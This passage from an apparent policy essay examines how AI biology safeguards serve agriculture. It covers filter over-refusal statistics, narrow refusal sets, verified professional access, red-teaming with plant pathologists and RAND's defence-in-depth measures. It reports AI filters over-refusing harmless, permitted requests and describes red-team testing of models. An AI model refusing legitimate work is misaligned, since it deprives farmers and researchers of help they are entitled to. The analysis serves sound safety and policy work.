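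Better training can improve a filter without this trade-off. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared filters on 300 harmless requests about proteins. Llama Guard 3, a general-purpose filter, blocked 11.3 percent of them, while BioSafe-Guard, a filter built for biology, blocked 1 percent. BioSafe-Guard still caught 92 percent of dangerous requests disguised as legitimate research. However, the 1 percent figure represents only three requests, and none of these tests used questions from farmers, so BioSafe-Guard's error rate on questions about livestock disease could be much higher.

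### Refusing a small set of requests

Marshall and colleagues would have models refuse only the information most useful for causing harm, rather than block whole areas of biology or permit nearly everything. In agriculture, models would still answer anyone's questions about symptoms, treatment, quarantine and most breeding research. Of all the remedies, this one suits farmers best because it doesn't require them to prove who they are.

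The difficulty is deciding which agricultural requests belong in the small set. BioTIER's 11 high-impact prompts are a start, but a filter needs far more examples. A developer who took examples only from human disease could build a narrow filter that omitted agriculture altogether.

### Verified access for professionals

Even a small set of refused requests will include some legitimate work, such as research on a livestock vaccine. Guerra's answer is managed access, in which a provider defines who counts as a legitimate user and gives those people the full tools. She compares it to the arrangements that let approved researchers use private human genome data. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), she responds to the worry that restrictions would slow science by proposing similar tiers of access to the biological datasets most open to misuse.

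Anthropic already runs a Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers professionals several Claude models with safeguards that permit more biology. A veterinary researcher or plant breeder might well qualify. The discounted subscription in Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* has a stricter requirement and is only for principal investigators, or their equivalents, at academic or nonprofit institutions. If providers applied that requirement to biology access, they would exclude vets in private practice, commercial breeders and nearly all farmers. They could instead check veterinary licences, or let an agriculture ministry vouch for its extension workers.

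Verifying a user's identity does not establish their intent. Anthropic told CBS News that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development, and at least one of the five cases involved a research institute (*Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). Some of these scientists might have passed a credential check, so providers would still have to monitor verified users. However, a person who has given a real name has more to lose.

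### Agricultural specialists in red teams

Vets and plant pathologists could help developers find dangerous requests that a model answers and routine ones that it refuses. Anthropic has already brought plant pathologists into its testing. According to *The Rice Blast Experiment Buried in Fable 5's Safety Report* (2026), it recruited six biologists with PhDs, some of them plant pathologists and the others general microbiologists. It paired each one with an expert in language models and gave each pair 16 hours with Claude Mythos 5 to solve a problem in defending a crop against disease.

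The experiment is welcome evidence that at least one developer has considered crops. But it tested what people could achieve with the model's cooperation, so it did not test refusals. Six pairs could also reveal only a very large difference between specialists and generalists. The same specialists could write matched prompts on human and crop diseases, which would cost little more and measure refusals directly.

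Specialists improve the other remedies by helping to decide which requests are high-risk and which professionals need access to the answers. But they can't make a safeguard work if the developer ignores agriculture when setting its thresholds.

### Safeguards outside the model

Refusals don't stop an attacker who never uses a commercial chatbot. The strategy that RAND (2026) published on 18 August therefore combines nine measures, on the assumption that a capable attacker can get past any one of them. RAND wrote it for human pandemics, so the last column of the table suggests what each group of measures would need to cover agriculture as well.

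| Purpose | Measures | What RAND proposes | What agriculture would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict information and AI tools | 3 | Safeguards for open models; managed access to sensitive systems | Rules that include animal and plant pathogens |
| Restrict materials | 1 | Checks on products and customers | Checks that cover the same pathogens |
| Deter attacks | 3 | Early warning, attribution and rapid response | Disease surveillance on farms |
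| Detect misuse | 2 | Monitoring of AI use; shared warning signs | A role for agriculture departments |

The second group includes DNA synthesis screening, in which suppliers check both the customer and the requested sequence. This doesn't burden farmers, because they don't order DNA. But the Belfer Center notes that US rules do not yet bind every private supplier, and CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that fixed lists of dangerous sequences won't be enough once people can easily design new organisms.

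The Belfer Center proposes adding a central system that predicts how ordered genetic sequences might affect human cells. A virus that harms only wheat or cattle could pass that check, so the screening meant to back up chatbot refusals could have the same gap that critics fear in the chatbots.

Hoard and colleagues want more surveillance of American crops. Surveillance has the broadest benefits because it detects natural and accidental outbreaks as well as deliberate ones. If investigators can also identify who caused a deliberate outbreak, attackers have more reason to fear getting caught.

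A lone person with few resources might give up after a refusal or a failed order. Well-funded groups and states may be immune to such controls, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, and governments have to deter them by making an attack less worthwhile. This difference matters a good deal for farming, because states ran the documented weapons programmes against agriculture and stricter chatbots would hinder them least.

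RAND's researchers also want companies and governments to share warning signs with each other. One odd question to a chatbot or one unusual order may mean nothing by itself, but several together form a pattern. For agriculture, veterinary laboratories and plant inspectors would have to take part, because they are more likely than an AI company to know whether a particular request is normal.

Some of these measures will take years to build, and RAND expects several to lose their effect if the United States acts alone. By contrast, Anthropic rewrote Fable 5's biology filter within weeks. Preventing misuse will therefore depend more on refusals in the meantime, so it is more important to know how models respond to questions about cattle or wheat pathogens.
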